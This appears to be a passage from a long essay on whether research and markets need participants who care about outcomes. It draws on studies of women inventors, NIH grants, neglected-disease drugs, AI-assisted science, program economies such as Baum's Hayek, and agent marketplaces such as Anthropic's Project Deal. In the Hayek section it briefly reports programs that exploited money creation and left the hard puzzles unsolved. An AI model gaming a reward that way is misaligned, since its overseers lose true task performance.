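Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who Do We Invent For?*, examined US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Koning explains in *Too few women get to invent* (The Conversation) that they used National Library of Medicine software to identify which of 441,504 patents focused on female or male health, based on each patent's title, abstract and the start of its summary. All-female teams were 35 percent more likely than all-male teams to patent something focused on women's health. About 12 in 100 of all patents had that focus, so the difference is roughly 16 in 100 for all-female teams against 12 for all-male teams. Koning estimates that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced 6,500 more inventions for women, an increase of 12 percent.

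The main confound is that women may have joined fields that already served women, such as breast cancer research, while men moved to other fields and total output stayed the same. In *Female Inventors and Inventions*, an earlier draft of the study, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2019) checked this by comparing patents on the same disease, using categories as narrow as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder. Choice of disease explained at most a third of the difference. The rest came from differences in what teams working on the same disease did. For example, women are more likely to test whether a drug has worse side effects in one sex.

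It also mattered who led the team. In the draft, a patent with a woman as lead inventor was 27 percent more likely to concern women's health than one from an all-male team, while a patent with a woman in a supporting role was only 14 percent more likely. In *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020) found that when women's share of inventors in a research area was 10 percentage points higher, the share of patents focused on women was 1.2 points higher, but only because of teams that women led. One would expect this if participants' concerns guide research, since junior researchers rarely choose the topic.

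The effect of women inventors on medicine as a whole is harder to estimate. Between the late 1970s and 2010, the share of biomedical patents with at least one woman inventor rose from about 12 to 35 percent, and the share focused on women's health rose by about 4 points from 9.5 percent. The draft attributes nearly half of that 4-point rise to women, but the calculation is doubtful. It multiplies a rise of 25 points in women's participation by 0.076 and treats the result as 1.9 points. The 0.076 is an elasticity, which relates percentage changes rather than points. At that elasticity, the near-tripling of women's participation would raise the number of inventions for women by 8 or 9 percent, which is about 0.8 of the 4 points. The 2020 estimate suggests a larger contribution. Koning and his co-authors do not claim to prove causation, because they had no sudden outside change in the number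 of women inventors to study, and they acknowledge that men also became more attentive to women's health.

These figures don't show how much of the pattern comes from caring about a need and how much from knowing about it. Linda Griffith, a professor at MIT, studies endometriosis, a painful condition that has affected her own life. Her experience may have given her a reason to work on it, but it would also have taught her things that a healthy colleague would have to read about. The draft attributes the pattern partly to differences in "awareness of and exposure to" diseases. If awareness accounts for most of the pattern, a man who listened carefully to patients could replace her, and perhaps a program could too.

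### Grant applications at the National Institutes of Health

Scientists who apply for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the R01, propose their own topics, so their applications are useful evidence of what concerns them. Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019), in *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, analysed 157,549 R01 applications from 2011 to 2015. The NIH funded 10.7 percent of the applications from Black scientists and 17.7 percent of those from white scientists. To see whether topic choice contributed to this gap, Hoppe and colleagues used software to sort the applications into 150 topics by the words they contained.

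Black applicants concentrated on a few of these topics. Eight of the 150 accounted for 37.5 percent of their applications, and another eight received none from them. Typical words in the first group were "socioeconomic", "disparity" and "adolescent", and in the second "cartilage", "prion" and "iron". Half of the Black scientists' applications involved human subjects, compared with 32 percent of the white scientists'. Hannah Valantine, a co-author of the study, gave the explanation that people go into science to improve things because they feel connected to their community and see its health disparities (KETR, 2019).

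Other explanations are possible. Black applicants were more often new to NIH funding, and a third of them worked at the institutions that received the least NIH money, compared with 22 percent of white applicants. A scientist without an expensive laboratory may study people in a neighbourhood for that reason alone. Hoppe and colleagues controlled for career stage and institution when they analysed awards, but not when they counted who proposed which topic.

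Six of the eight topics that Black applicants favoured had below-average award rates. Among applications that reviewers had selected for discussion, topic choice explained 21 percent of the racial gap in awards after controls for past publications, past grants and other factors. Adding topic to those controls reduced the gap from 3.2 to 2.5 percentage points. In the earlier decision about which applications to discuss, it reduced the gap only from 8.6 to 8.2 points. Across both stages, topic accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap that the other controls leave.

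Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers preferred some topics, although research on topics whose applications were least successful went on to be at least as influential as research on the most successful ones. But the reviewers may not be responsible, because they scored the topics that Black applicants preferred about as well as others. Applications on those topics went mainly to NIH institutes that fund a low proportion of the applications they receive. An applicant's concerns can therefore lead them to propose a question that goes unfunded because of the size of an institute's budget.

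### Diseases of people who cannot pay

Patients with sleeping sickness want a cure as much as anyone. In *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013) used records from regulators and the World Health Organization to count the new products approved for such diseases from 2000 to 2011. They defined 49 diseases of mainly poor countries as neglected, including malaria and tuberculosis but not HIV. These diseases accounted for 37 of the 850 new products, and for only four of the 336 that contained a new chemical compound rather than a new form or use of an old one.

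The table compares new compounds with each disease group's burden, which the World Health Organization measures in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. The last column is calculated from Pedrique and colleagues' figures.

| Disease group | Share of the world's burden | New compounds | New compounds per 10 million healthy years lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5% | 81 | 10.2 |
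| HIV/AIDS | 4% | 12 | 2.1 |
| Heart and circulatory disease | 10% | 29 | 1.9 |
| Neglected diseases | 11% | 4 | 0.25 |

Disease burden is an imperfect measure of how much new medicine people need. Diarrhoeal diseases make up almost half of the neglected burden, and clean water prevents many of them, but excluding diarrhoeal diseases raises the last figure only to 0.34. Some diseases are also scientifically harder than others, though that would hardly explain why the harder ones are so concentrated among the poor. HIV, which also infects people in rich countries, is a more telling comparison. Relative to burden, companies produced eight times as many new compounds for HIV as for the neglected diseases.

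Pedrique and colleagues cite two causes that earlier work had identified: the lack of financial return for companies and governments' failure to make up for it. Patients have the concern but lack the purchasing power, and the market weights people's wants by wealth, as it did in the exchange economy of A and B. Large private companies registered only seven of the 37 products. Two of the 37, from Sanofi Pasteur MSD and GlaxoSmithKline, were vaccines against rotavirus, which also infects children in rich countries.

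Money from governments and charities has not closed the gap. According to Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024 Executive Summary* (2025), funders spent 4.17 billion dollars on research into neglected diseases in 2023, nearly 650 million less than at the peak in 2018. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) reports that tuberculosis research received 806 million dollars, although countries had agreed at the United Nations that year to a target of 5 billion a year.

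### Needs that researchers do not share

The same field provides evidence against the idea that research follows researchers' own needs. Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* reports that most of the money for global health research goes to high-income countries, so many of the people who work on malaria or river blindness are unlikely ever to catch the disease they study. One of the 37 products, a combination treatment for sleeping sickness, reached the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines through the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit in Geneva that employed some of Pedrique's co-authors.

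In such cases, the funder may be the one who cares about the problem. The chemist who tests compounds against the sleeping sickness parasite can work to an assigned value, as the hotel's fish buyer does. She may also care about the patients, but the work could go ahead if she did not. The research then depends on what the funder cares about. According to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions*, the Gates Foundation provided 83 percent of all philanthropic money for neglected diseases in 2023, so most of that money could disappear if the foundation changed its mind.

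Customers can also influence what gets invented. Even in 2010, teams with at least as many women as men accounted for only 16.2 percent of biomedical patents. If those teams were 35 percent more likely than the others to invent for women, they produced about a fifth of that year's inventions for women, and mostly male teams produced the rest. The men on those teams did not need to have a condition to work on it, since they could expect hospitals and patients to buy the result.

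In the 2019 draft, Koning and his co-authors tried to measure this demand using surgical patents. They reasoned that if doctors and patients want more treatments for a disease, surgical inventions for it should increase along with drugs. Few women worked on surgical inventions throughout the period, so these patents could reflect demand separately from the inventors' sex. The number of female-focused surgical patents did help predict the number of female-focused drug patents. Accounting for this hardly changed the estimated influence of women inventors, so demand and the inventors' sex each seem to matter.

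Demand was not enough, even though many American women, unlike most sleeping sickness patients, can pay for medicine or have insurance that does. Patients cannot order a treatment that nobody has thought of, any more than diners could order monkfish before a cook tried it. Somebody first has to notice the need and believe that others have it too. The idea must then get past investors and managers, who may not recognise that patients would buy the treatment. Koning writes that women scientists are 40 percent less likely than men to commercialise their research, partly because of biased early feedback on ideas for women's health.

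### Scientists who use AI tools

AI allows a different comparison, because it can change how scientists work without changing their concerns. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognise papers that used AI identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75 percent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, so anyone who works for credit has a reason to adopt it.

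Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field they sampled 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that did not, measured the distance from the centre of each group to its farthest paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The range was 4.63 percent smaller for the AI papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 percent less often, which suggests that their authors watched one another's progress less than Polanyi's jigsaw helpers would.

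The result does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. It compares equal samples of AI papers and other papers, and AI papers could cover less ground than the rest and still add something new to the total. AI papers also share a vocabulary of networks and training data, which may place them closer together in the software's space even when their subjects differ. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish causation and they missed papers whose authors used AI without mentioning it. Most of the methods in their data predate large language models, so they call their findings on recent tools preliminary.

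Researchers probably use AI most where data are plentiful. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used. But people chose which data to collect, so a tool that draws scientists towards plentiful data also draws them towards what earlier researchers and funders thought worth measuring. Drug trials, for example, long included few women, so a scientist who searches their records for new treatments will find less about women's reactions.

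*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, found that individual papers using AI tended to be more novel and to attract more citations, especially when researchers adapted AI to the problems of their field instead of using it ready-made. Both findings can be true. If ten geologists each apply a new method to the same well-mapped valley, every paper may be original even though together they study only one valley.

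Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, went further and replaced the person who proposes the idea. They had five automated research systems, running on five language models, generate 219,655 ideas in various fields. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same research areas, stayed much closer to the literature they started from than later human work did, and fell in areas where past research had less impact.

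This is the most direct evidence of what happens when participants without needs of their own choose the questions, but the comparison with human papers is uneven. Many authors with different training wrote those papers, while five models produced all the ideas. Several hundred thousand proposals from five people might also look repetitive, however much those people cared. The human papers had also passed review by colleagues and referees, unlike the models' ideas. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the agents stayed close to the existing literature because nothing outside it mattered to them, or because there were so few of them and they had read much the same things.

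## Economies of programs that pay one another

Tang and Yang's research systems generated more than 200,000 ideas but lost nothing when their ideas were poor. Other computer scientists have built systems that penalize mistakes. In these, many small programs compete for the right to act, pay one another for it, and disappear when they run out of money. These systems use the rules of a market without the people, so their results bear directly on whether parts that pursue no goals can make up a capable whole.

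### Holland's bucket brigade

When a long series of steps ends in success, it is hard to tell which of them helped. A chess program may win because of a move it made forty turns earlier. In 1985 the computer scientist John Holland proposed using payments to solve this problem. His system consisted of rules that bid to post messages on a shared board, each rule having a condition and an action. Rules paid the rules that had acted before them, so a reward at the end of a chain would gradually reach its beginning. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

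*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes how Jürgen Schmidhuber and Eric Baum tightened the scheme. Schmidhuber let the programs set their own bids and required that payments neither create nor destroy money. Baum added strict property rights.

Under the resulting payment rule, each program pays its bid to the program that acted just before it, and the first program pays the system's operator. Suppose programs A, B and C win auctions with bids of 5, 8 and 10, then act in turn on a task. A pays 5 to the operator, B pays 8 to A, and C pays 10 to B. If the task succeeds, C collects a reward of 20.

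| Program | Pays | Receives | Net if the task succeeds | Net if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to the house | 8 from B | +3 | +3 |
| B | 8 to A | 10 from C | +2 | +2 |
| C | 10 to B | 20 or nothing | +10 | −10 |

A and B profit even when the task fails, because C has already paid for the position they left it, but this cannot last long. Suppose each program starts with 9 units and the task fails every time. After the first attempt, C has −1 and drops out. On the second, nobody buys from B, which falls from 11 units to 3, and the third bankrupts it. A then has 18 units, but it pays the house 5 on each attempt and gets nothing back, so it goes bankrupt four attempts later.

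Success also raises bids earlier in the chain. If the task succeeds every time, a copy of C could bid 11 and still gain 9, and another copy could bid 12. Competition pushes the last bid towards 20, which makes B's position more profitable and attracts copies of B, and so on back to the start of the chain. If the task succeeds only half the time, the bids move towards 10 instead. The price of a position therefore comes to approximate its expected reward. B can respond to that price without knowing what C does next, much as the sardine canner could respond to the price of tin without hearing about the mine.

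### Baum's Hayek machine

Baum introduced his system, Hayek, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version that begins with random computer code. Each program examines the current position, simulates its own actions, and returns a number, which it bids if it has enough money. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid.

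Programs that grow rich produce slightly altered copies of themselves. A parent gives its copy some starting capital and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. Every program pays a tiny tax on the computing it uses, and the system deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

The main test was a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a model, and the other three together hold the same blocks in random order. The system has to move blocks one at a time among these three stacks until one particular stack matches the model, and then declare that it is done. It earns a reward equal to the height of the model, and nothing for a partial copy. In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic also supplied a function that counts how many blocks, from the bottom up, are already correct.

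| System | Largest puzzles it solved |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 4 blocks |
| Neural network with the counting function | 8 blocks |
| Hayek without the counting function | About 50 blocks |
| Hayek with the counting function | 100 blocks almost every time, and nearly 90 percent of 200-block puzzles in the best run |

The neural networks attempted an easier version of the puzzle, in which they did not have to signal that they had finished. Planning programs did better, and one solved an easier 100-block puzzle in 11 minutes, but its programmers had given it the goal. Hayek had to learn from the rewards alone that the goal was to copy the model.

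In the successful runs, a thousand or more programs fell into three groups, which Baum and Durdanovic call cleaners, stackers and closers, though nobody wrote them to fill these roles. At the start, one of the lower blocks in the target stack is usually wrong. Stackers bid in proportion to the number of correct blocks, so they bid low, and a cleaner wins and removes some blocks. Once the wrong blocks are gone, the stackers compete, and the one whose moves would add the most correct blocks bids the most. When the stack is complete, a closer outbids the rest and ends the puzzle, which the programs have solved without any one of them containing the plan.

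The counting function, however, came close to giving the programs the relevant feature, so the runs without it are better evidence that such an economy can find relevant features by itself. In those runs, the programs evolved a rough way of counting the positions where the two stacks matched. After Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that picks at random between two pieces of code, the programs consistently evolved the exact function. This made them perhaps a hundred times slower, and after a week of computing they could reliably solve only 20-block puzzles.

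They did this with instructions Baum and Durdanovic had provided for looking up a block's colour and comparing two colours. The economy could discover which combinations of its instructions mattered, but a person had to see when it needed different instructions. One early set for Rubik's cube referred only to coloured squares, and no combination of them could express the idea of one of the small cubes that make up the puzzle. Baum and Durdanovic noticed this and wrote a new set. With help of this kind, Hayek learned to restore about 80 percent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns, but in every version it stopped improving after a few days.

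### Why Baum insisted on property rights

Baum and Durdanovic require that everything in such an economy has an owner, that programs trade only voluntarily, and that any money one program pays goes to another. If these conditions hold and programs that trade at a loss go broke, a new program can make money only by raising the total that the system earns from outside. Baum and Durdanovic credit Mark Miller and Eric Drexler with related ideas from 1988.

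Holland's system broke the first condition. Many rules were active at once and usually shared the reward, so none of them clearly owned it. Suppose two rules finish a task every time and split a reward of 20. A useless rule then becomes active at the moment of payment and spoils one attempt in ten. The average reward falls to 18, split three ways, so the useless rule receives an average of 6 per attempt even though it makes the system worse. Baum and Durdanovic observe that systems like Holland's never formed chains of rules that solved interesting problems.

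Hayek avoids this by auctioning the entire puzzle to one program at a time. Only the owner can act on it, sell it or collect the reward. The owner can also keep the puzzle by making the highest bid, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. A vandal can therefore get a promising position only by outbidding every other program.

The system must also conserve money. If it added one unit to every payment, one program could move a block from left to right and another could move it back, each paying 5 and receiving 6, and both would grow rich without solving anything. When Baum and Durdanovic let their programs create money, the programs learned to exploit this and left the hard puzzles unsolved. When money leaked out too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. In another experiment, they chose each auction's winner by lottery, with higher bidders more likely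 to win, as some of Holland's successors recommended. That system never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks.

These failures resemble the one in Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories, where selection spread whatever methods produced the most publications. Selecting programs by payment works only if they must do the job to get paid.

Baum's results also bear on Mises's claim that only people who risk their own money can be trusted with investment. The programs in Baum's Hayek system own what they work on and lose their capital if they overvalue it. Ownership and loss did much of what Mises expected of them, even though the programs had no fear of ruin and took no satisfaction in profit. It was enough that losses changed which programs remained, at least for puzzles that the system could try millions of times, always learning whether it had succeeded. A country deciding whether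 to build a cannery cannot repeat the investment millions of times to find out which manager's estimate was right.

### Language models in place of random code

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) revived the idea with much more capable components. Every agent runs on the same language model, which never changes. Agents differ in two written prompts, one describing when to act and the other how. Each agent also has a bid and a balance. At every step, the highest bidder among the agents whose conditions for acting are met takes its turn, pays the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward.

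After each task, every agent pays rent, so idle agents lose money too. Agents with negative balances disappear. The system creates replacements by slightly altering the prompts of rich agents and by rewriting the prompts of bankrupt ones to correct their mistakes. A new agent bids slightly more than its highest-bidding competitor, so it is certain to get a try, and its bid then stays fixed.

Economy of Minds uses fixed bids, a large change from Baum's design, in which a program's bid was its estimate of the position it could reach. A high fixed bid reflects no one's estimate and becomes informative only over time, because an agent that earns less than it pays goes bankrupt. An agent's balance also has no direct influence on how it works, since the model chooses each action from the prompt and the state of the task.

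Qi and colleagues tested the system in five areas, including school mathematics and questions about company accounts. For the mathematics, they limited planners, executors and verifiers to about 128 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so that no agent could solve a problem alone. With Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model, accuracy on the MATH test rose from 15.9 to 57.0 percent over the training. The same model scores 51.9 percent when it attempts whole problems by itself.

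However, 57.0 percent was the economy's best run, and its average was 43.9 percent, below the single agent's 51.9 percent. The single agent's score is also a published result for a model that had not practised on the training problems. The comparison therefore shows that an economy of handicapped agents can sometimes catch up with a single unhandicapped agent, but not that the economy is better.

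On the financial questions, Qi and colleagues removed parts of the market one at a time, which gives a closer look at what it contributed. Each agent in the market could use only one of four research tools, while the single agent used for comparison had all four.

| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Complete economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
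| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No altered copies of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No rewritten versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, while removing the rewritten agents lowered it by 26.5. In this experiment, the system seems to have gained much more from replacing bad prompts than from letting agents bid for their turn. The version that never rewrote failed agents finished well below the 45 percent that the population scored before any training, so bankruptcy without good replacements made performance worse.

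The test sets were probably small. Nearly all the scores for single runs on the financial questions are multiples of 5, which is what a set of 20 questions would produce. If so, the auctions added less than one correct answer per run. The same caution applies to a set of scientific research questions, where the best run scored 20 percent and a competing system 5 percent. On 20 questions, that would be four correct answers against one. The results also depended on settings that the experimenters chose. Multiplying the rent by ten or the reward by four lowered the average on MATH by two or three points, and presenting the hardest problems first lowered the final score from about 57 to 47 percent.

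Qi and colleagues name the unchanging model as the main limitation. It also matters for the argument from precedent, because Baum's programs began as random code and gained all their abilities through selection. A language model has already learned from human writing which facts people use to answer an accounting question. An agent with just a search tool can therefore still recognise a relevant page, and the economy only decides which agent goes next.

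### Where the reward comes from

In both systems, the builders decide what earns money. Baum and Durdanovic paid for an exact copy of the model stack. Qi and colleagues paid for correct answers or, in a chip-design task, for using less energy and time than any earlier attempt. If Baum and Durdanovic had paid for tall stacks of any colour, the same auctions would have produced programs that piled up blocks regardless of colour, just as the water auction served the van owner once he held the hospital's card.

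Researchers in this area usually state this openly. Wolpert and Tumer's *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (1999) defines the systems it studies partly by their lack of central control and partly by a supplied "world utility function", which scores everything the system does. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest replacing the reward with "consumers" who bid for the states of the world they want. The system would then be in the position of Lange's state enterprises, whose managers took instructions from a board but made what shoppers would pay for.

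Agents still have something to discover when the reward is supplied. In the chip-design task, they had to arrange a neural network's calculations so that a chip would do them efficiently. They repeatedly settled on keeping each running total in the chip's fastest memory while adding to it. Qi and colleagues had not suggested this and rewarded only breaking the record. On the calculations where this technique helped most, the resulting designs were between 12 and 37 times better than those of a specialised program. Engineers already knew the technique, so the language model had very likely read about it. But some agent still had to apply it to a problem where nobody had mentioned it, which is a good part of recognising relevance.

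Nothing in the same experiments resembles a decision to stop designing chips and look at something else. A reward for lowering the energy bill gives no agent a reason to ask whether the chip is worth making.

### Agents that trade for people

Other economies of language models take their standard from outside in a more familiar way, because each agent buys and sells for somebody. *The Coasean Singularity* predicts that such agents will greatly reduce the cost of searching and bargaining, and treats demand for them as derived from people's other wants. It describes users as weighing the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort the agent saves them.

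*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a test market of this kind built by Microsoft. Agents representing people do all the buying and selling, and each has different information, as Hayek's traders did. Bansal and colleagues compared consumers' gains with those under several simple alternatives and with the best achievable result. Consumers gained less when their agents had more options.

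A longer list of offers cannot make a careful shopper worse off, because she can ignore the extra ones. If the agents did worse with a longer list, they must have failed to pick out the offers that mattered. This is the frame problem in ordinary shopping, and competition among the sellers did not solve it.

In Project Swap, which Chen and colleagues summarise, Hitzig and colleagues (2026) had agents trade books on behalf of 201 people under fixed rules. The outcome fell short of the best possible one, and 85 percent of the shortfall came from how the agents represented their owners' preferences. Gode and Sunder's traders could not make this mistake because each was given its value. When agents must get the values from people, most of the shortfall can arise before trading starts.

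Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows in more detail how an agent learns what a person wants. In December 2025 the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to bargain. Agents then negotiated on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. In the version whose deals counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in the goods. Participants rated the fairness of the deals at about 4 on a 1-to-7 scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

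One agent inferred its owner's taste almost perfectly from a short interview, then bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Owning a snowboard is a reason not to buy another. A person would hardly think to mention this to an agent, but would never overlook it when shopping for himself.

Anthropic ran three more versions to compare models. In two of them, each person's agent was randomly assigned either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got 2.68 dollars more on average and Opus buyers paid 2.45 dollars less, when the median price was 12 dollars. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for 65 dollars, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for 38. The people with the weaker agent did not notice. They found their deals as fair as the others did, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred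 what Haiku had got them. In the exchange economy of A and B, a want counted in proportion to its owner's wealth, and here it also counted in proportion to the quality of the owner's software.

Instructions about style had no measurable effect. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about 6 dollars more, but almost entirely because they had named higher prices in the interview. This was a small trial among volunteers from the company that makes the models. *Agentic Interactions* reports a stronger influence when people wrote the instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied, if anything, more widely than when people bargained in person. Much of the variation depended on who had written the instructions, often more than on the information or software that the agents shared. If people's own characteristics still affect the results when agents negotiate for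 them, that supports the view that a market passes on what people bring to it.

Some preferences are hard to delegate to an agent. One of Anthropic's employees asked his agent to be nice and not to haggle, because the buyers would be his colleagues. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games with three kinds of help. They most liked an adviser whose suggestions they could accept or reject, but groups gained most when an autonomous agent bargained for them. People had overridden or softened the adviser's offers to make them safer and more in keeping with social norms. This counts as a loss when measured by total gain from trade, but the players may have preferred it, in which case the measure left out part of what they cared about.

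Researchers sometimes avoid the difficulty by using fictional people. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which 100 agents trade for 30 days, each for an invented person with a written character. *Diagon* (2026) lets agents buy and sell work among themselves, removes those that lose money, and prompts some to be honest, some adversarial and some collaborative. Such markets help find failures before they affect real customers, but they can't show whether anyone got what they wanted.

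### Prices that drift away from wants

Companies are already building the means for agents to trade at scale. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* lists technical standards that let an agent reach a service, pay for it, and prove its own identity and record. None of these standards yet determines who gets a resource when many agents want the same one. Auction rules could do this, and the experiments with random traders suggest that they would do it well, given sound values.

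*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) examines what happens if the values are unsound. Nobody can write down their preferences over every possible purchase, so an agent that shops for a person will sometimes choose wrongly, and if enough agents do, prices stop reflecting what people want. In the exchange economy of A and B, suppose each wants to spend half its wealth on each good, but B's agent mistakenly spends three quarters on x. The price of x rises by half, just as if B wanted more of it, and B ends up with the same amount of x but half as much y. Other buyers who respond to the price will then use less x, although it is no scarcer and nobody wants more of it than before.

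*An Economy of AI Agents* also considers agents that both produce and buy goods, and that observe people's preferences imperfectly. Machines whose demands have diverged from people's can then multiply. In every stable outcome, AI produces only for AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Prices still balance supply and demand, but they no longer reflect what anyone wants. This theoretical result describes an extreme case and requires machines whose purchases no owner controls.

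Project Deal came nearest to having an agent that bought for itself, though only with permission. An Anthropic employee called Mikaela told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under five dollars. It chose 19 ping-pong balls and offered three dollars for them, calling them "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". It is doubtful that this expressed a wish. Another agent in the same market mentioned having just moved house, and Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person online. Mikaela's agent did choose the balls over hundreds of other items, but the budget and the idea of a present came from her. Anthropic's staff now keep the balls in their office on Claude's behalf.

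## Whether the concerns must belong to the participants

If people can supply the wants from outside, as Mikaela did for her agent, a capable system might consist entirely of parts that carry out tasks for them and want nothing themselves. Drexler has worked out this possibility in the most detail.

### General competence from bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task, and objects to picturing it as a mind with aims of its own. A translation program could draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still only translate text. For Drexler, general intelligence is the ability to develop new services as new tasks come up, and no single program needs to have this ability. He models this on existing research and development, in which engineers split a project into tasks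 and hand some to tools. He adds that today's superhuman competence is found in organisations, where specialists divide the work.

To have open-ended competence, such a system must match an unforeseen task to the right service. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors (lists of numbers), arranged so that similar ones point in similar directions. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for language and one for machinery. A translator is at (1, 0), a pump repairer at (0, 1), and a service that explains technical manuals at (0.6, 0.8). A farmer wants to know what a warning light on an imported pump means, which is a task at (0.8, 0.6). The system scores each service by multiplying its numbers by the task's matching numbers and adding the results. The translator scores 0.8, the repairer 0.6 and the manual service 0.96, so the system chooses the manual service. If no service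 scores well, the system passes the task to a service that develops new ones.

This is a plausible way of finding what bears on a request, but it depends on someone making the request. Without the farmer's request, there is no vector to compare, and no service is more relevant than another. The result also depends on the earlier training examples, which determine which tasks lie close together.

Drexler accepts this. He wants services "guided by concrete human goals", and his list of tasks for advanced AI starts with modelling human concerns. He also expected people to keep defining the spaces that automated research would search "for some time to come". Baum and Durdanovic defined such a space for their programs when they rewrote the instructions for Rubik's cube.

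### Markets that include people

Drexler would have machines learn what people care about partly from books, news, films and other records. The computer scientist Michael Jordan prefers to keep the people in the system. *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) argues that a market is a better metaphor for emerging AI systems than a chatbot or a personal secretary, because many people and machines take part in these systems and each knows different things. Jordan contrasts his approach with research on artificial collectives, such as Wolpert and Tumer's, in which a designer chooses what each agent values. People's goals, he writes, "are to be understood and respected, not designed".

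One of his reasons is that people know things they would rather not reveal, and collecting more data does not remove this problem. He describes a buyer who tests products from suppliers who may know which of their products are bad. Suppose a bad product passes the test 5 percent of the time and a good one 80 percent. A supplier pays 10,000 euros to enter a product and earns 200,000 if it passes. A bad product then earns 10,000 on average, which only covers the fee, while a good one brings an average profit of 150,000, so suppliers have no reason to enter products they know are bad. If passing were worth 400,000, each bad product would bring an average profit of 10,000, and the buyer could expect many of them.

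This contract depends on suppliers who care about money, and it would fail if a program entered products at random. But the buyer needs the contract only because the suppliers care about money, and a program that truthfully reported each product's quality would serve the buyer better. So the suppliers' concerns are partly an obstacle that the rules have to overcome.

The customers' concerns are harder to replace. In another of Jordan's examples, a platform offers people a service and sells their data to other companies. Users get nothing for their lost privacy, so they are likely to leave. The platform can keep them by adding noise to the data, which hides individuals but lowers the price the other companies will pay. How much privacy matters depends on people who can refuse to take part. A model trained on past records could estimate how much they mind, but the platform would face no pressure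 unless somebody acted on the estimate.

### The argument from weights

These two proposals leave the concerns with people, and there is a general argument that somebody has to have them.

1. A system that sorts what matters from what does not must rank some options above others.
2. To rank options, it needs weights, which set how much each feature of an option counts.
3. The weights come from the participants, the users, the designers, or survival, which favours whatever lasts.
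4. The rules for combining the parts contain no weights.
5. Therefore, combining parts does not by itself produce a standard of what matters.

The second step is true if "weights" has a broad meaning. A queue ranks people without any calculation, but it still gives weight only to arrival time. But the system as a whole does not need one consistent set of weights. Drexler points out that there is no standard way to add up the preferences of several agents, and that one service can usefully criticise another's proposals. Suppose three reviewers rank three plans as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majorities give the panel no consistent overall ranking, although each reviewer has one.

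The list in the third step leaves out records of what people did and wrote, from which language models learn what is usually relevant. Few of the writers meant to instruct a machine, and many are dead, so a model's weights can remain in use after the concerns that shaped them are gone.

The fourth step is false as it stands, because rules do favour some things. An auction favours people with money, a queue favours people with time, and Baum's tax on computing favoured programs that ran quickly. Negishi's weights depended on how much the participants owned. Rules therefore affect how much each participant's wants count, but they do not provide the wants. For example, an auction can determine who gets water, but it does not make people want water more than gravel.

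With that correction the conclusion holds, but it is weaker than critics of goal-free composition need. It shows only that the standard has to come from somewhere, and Drexler's standard comes from the people who request services. To show that the parts themselves must care, critics have to argue that weights supplied from outside are not enough.

### Beings with something to lose

The philosopher Hans Jonas provided a basis for such an argument in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone or a switched-off machine, an organism can exist only by constantly exchanging material with its surroundings, which is why food, cold and predators matter to it. Jonas distinguished between having a purpose and serving one. A torpedo that steers towards a ship serves the purpose of the people who launched it but has nothing to gain by hitting the ship.

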